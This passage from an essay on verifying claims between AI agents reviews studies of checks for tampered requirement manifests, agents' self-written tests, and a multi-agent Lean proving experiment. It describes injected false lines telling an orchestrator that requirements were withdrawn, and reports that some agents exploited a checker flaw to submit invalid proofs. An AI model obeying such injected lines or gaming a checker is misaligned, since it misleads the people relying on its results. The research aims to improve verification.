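Chen and colleagues also compared the code that checks decisions with a language-model checker. Both received the same manifest and decision, and the language-model checker's verdict had no effect on the outcome. In the Qwen3-8B runs with false tool results, 61 first decisions broke a requirement. The code caught 78.7% of them and the language-model checker caught 59.0%. The code's false-alarm rate was also 42.9 percentage points lower on a separate group of 28 decisions that met every requirement. The other two models made only 4 and 11 violating decisions in the equivalent test, too few for a useful comparison.

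The code always correctly determines whether a sum exceeds a limit, so the violations it missed must have come from wrong or missing conditions in the manifest. Consistent with this, Qwen3-8B's runs in another test produced no violations when the researchers supplied a perfect manifest, with or without interference. Without interference, Qwen's own manifests captured 85.1% of the requirements, and 29.6% of their items didn't match a real requirement. Most of the extra items were preferences that the model had treated as mandatory.

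A language-model checker did little to stop tampering, even when it could block decisions. Paired with the ordinary structured list, it left violations in 52.1% of Qwen3-8B's runs, 83.3% of gpt-oss-20b's and 94.4% of gemma-4-12b's. The checker read the altered requirement and had no original to compare it with. The same problem arises when a checker compares an answer with a false document that the answer's author also used.

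The last row of the table shows the main weakness of signing. The researchers added a false line to the orchestrator's input stating that a requirement had been withdrawn or changed, or should be left out. The quotation check couldn't catch this because the line was part of the text it searched. In every violation in the signed runs, the manifest was already wrong when the code signed it, so the receiver got an authentic copy of the wrong requirements.

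The researchers then designed checks to run before signing. For example, they test whether each quotation comes from text the user wrote and whether the manifest covers every sentence containing a word such as "must". On the recorded runs, the checks blocked all the violations caused by the false lines, but they also refused 45.8% of ordinary requests with Qwen3-8B, 11.1% with gpt-oss-20b and 22.2% with gemma-4-12b. The researchers had based some of the word lists on the false lines, so I expect the checks to miss more violations when an attacker uses different wording.

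The method also needs requirements that a program can test. A spending limit is easy to test, but "charge whatever late fee the contract allows" requires someone to read the contract first. If a model reads it and mistakes a 2% fee for 5%, the code will enforce the wrong fee.

### Tests written by the author of the solution

When an agent writes its own test, the result can also depend on the agent's understanding. Suppose a contract allows a late fee after 60 days, but an agent misreads this and writes code that charges the fee after 30. It then writes a test to confirm that an invoice 31 days overdue incurs the fee. The test passes, and a PCM record of the result would be genuine.

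In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how reliable such checks are. They studied ten agents that solve tasks by typing commands into a computer, using a benchmark called TerminalBench2.1. The study had three steps:

1. Language models read the record of each run, found the point at which the agent first had a complete solution, and noted whether the agent's own checks then found a problem.
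2. The researchers replayed the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh environment.
3. They ran the benchmark's official tests on the result to find out whether the solution was right.

The agents checked their first complete solution 99.5% of the time. On average, their checks passed 90.3% of the right solutions but found a problem in only 61.4% of the wrong ones. A solution was wrong 92.7% of the time when a check found a problem, but right only 51.5% of the time when it found none.

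That last figure partly reflects how hard the tasks were. The averages imply that only about 31% of first solutions were right, and that passing the agent's own check raised the chance of a solution being right to 52%. If 80% of first solutions had been right and the checks had worked equally well, about 90% of those that passed would have been right. This calculation is rough because the rates differed between agents.

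Repeated misreadings are one plausible reason for the missed errors, and tests that cover too little are another. A check is more informative when part of the answer comes from an outside source that doesn't share the agent's assumptions. In one example, an agent wrote a script that waits for a database to start. When the agent chose to test it with a more detailed address, the database software reported that there was no database called "db:5432". The script had used the server's name and port number as the database name.

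Self-testing still helps the agent that wrote the solution. The agents repaired only 49.4% of the errors their checks detected, but their accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 points between the first solution and the last. Luo and colleagues also trained three smaller models on examples in which a stronger model checked and repaired the smaller models' solutions. This training raised the smaller models' success rates by 9.7 to 16.9 points.

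However, "my tests passed" is fairly weak evidence for a receiver, even with a record of the passing run. The receiver would do better to run tests that someone else wrote from the original requirements. If it has to rely on the sender's tests, it can at least read them for assumptions such as the 30-day limit.

### Copies that inspected each other's proofs

Another agent running on the same model can sometimes do this inspection. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, worked on 71 mathematical problems. They wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check mathematical reasoning. The agents had a public message board, private messages, a shared library of accepted proofs and a channel for reporting faults.

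The instructions required genuine proofs, but the automated checker accepted some invalid ones. The group had solved 37 problems correctly before one agent discovered this flaw. Over the next 27 minutes or so, agents used invalid proofs to claim the other 34.

Other agents discovered the problem through the shared library. An agent called prover-beta lost a difficult problem to a competitor, read the accepted proof and saw that it wasn't genuine. It warned other agents privately, filed fault reports and stopped work until someone fixed the checker. Another agent, prover-rho, tested the fault and confirmed that the checker accepted invalid proofs. It posted a warning on the public board, filed a report explaining the fault and left the experiment. Others began to examine suspicious proofs more closely, and some called for the affected problems to be reopened. According to Kumari, the researchers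 hadn't instructed the agents to respond this way.

About 24% of the agents reported the problem, 14% used invalid proofs themselves, and 62% remained unaware. So about 24 of the roughly 38 agents that knew about the problem reported it, which is evidence that copies of a model can catch each other's false claims. The invalid proofs came from agents exploiting a fault in the checker. A copy that read them had no particular reason to find them convincing, whereas it would tend to repeat mistakes like the wrong answers in the medical-image study.

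Whether agents could check a message also depended on their access to the work behind it. "I proved this theorem" would have been a reported event if the agents had seen only the announcement. Because the proof was in the library, it was a re-derivable claim that any agent could examine. Other agents could likewise repeat Prover-rho's test instead of relying on its warning.

The 24% isn't a detection rate, because some of the agents that reported the problem may have learned of it from a warning, and many of the 62% may never have opened an invalid proof. To measure how well copies detect invalid work, researchers would need to give each agent a known mix of valid and invalid proofs and include a comparison group running on a different model.

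The reports also didn't stop the invalid proofs. The agents couldn't remove a proof, reopen a problem or block another agent, and nobody monitored the reporting channel in real time. A payments agent that finds a false claim in a message can do more than report it, since it can refuse to make the payment.
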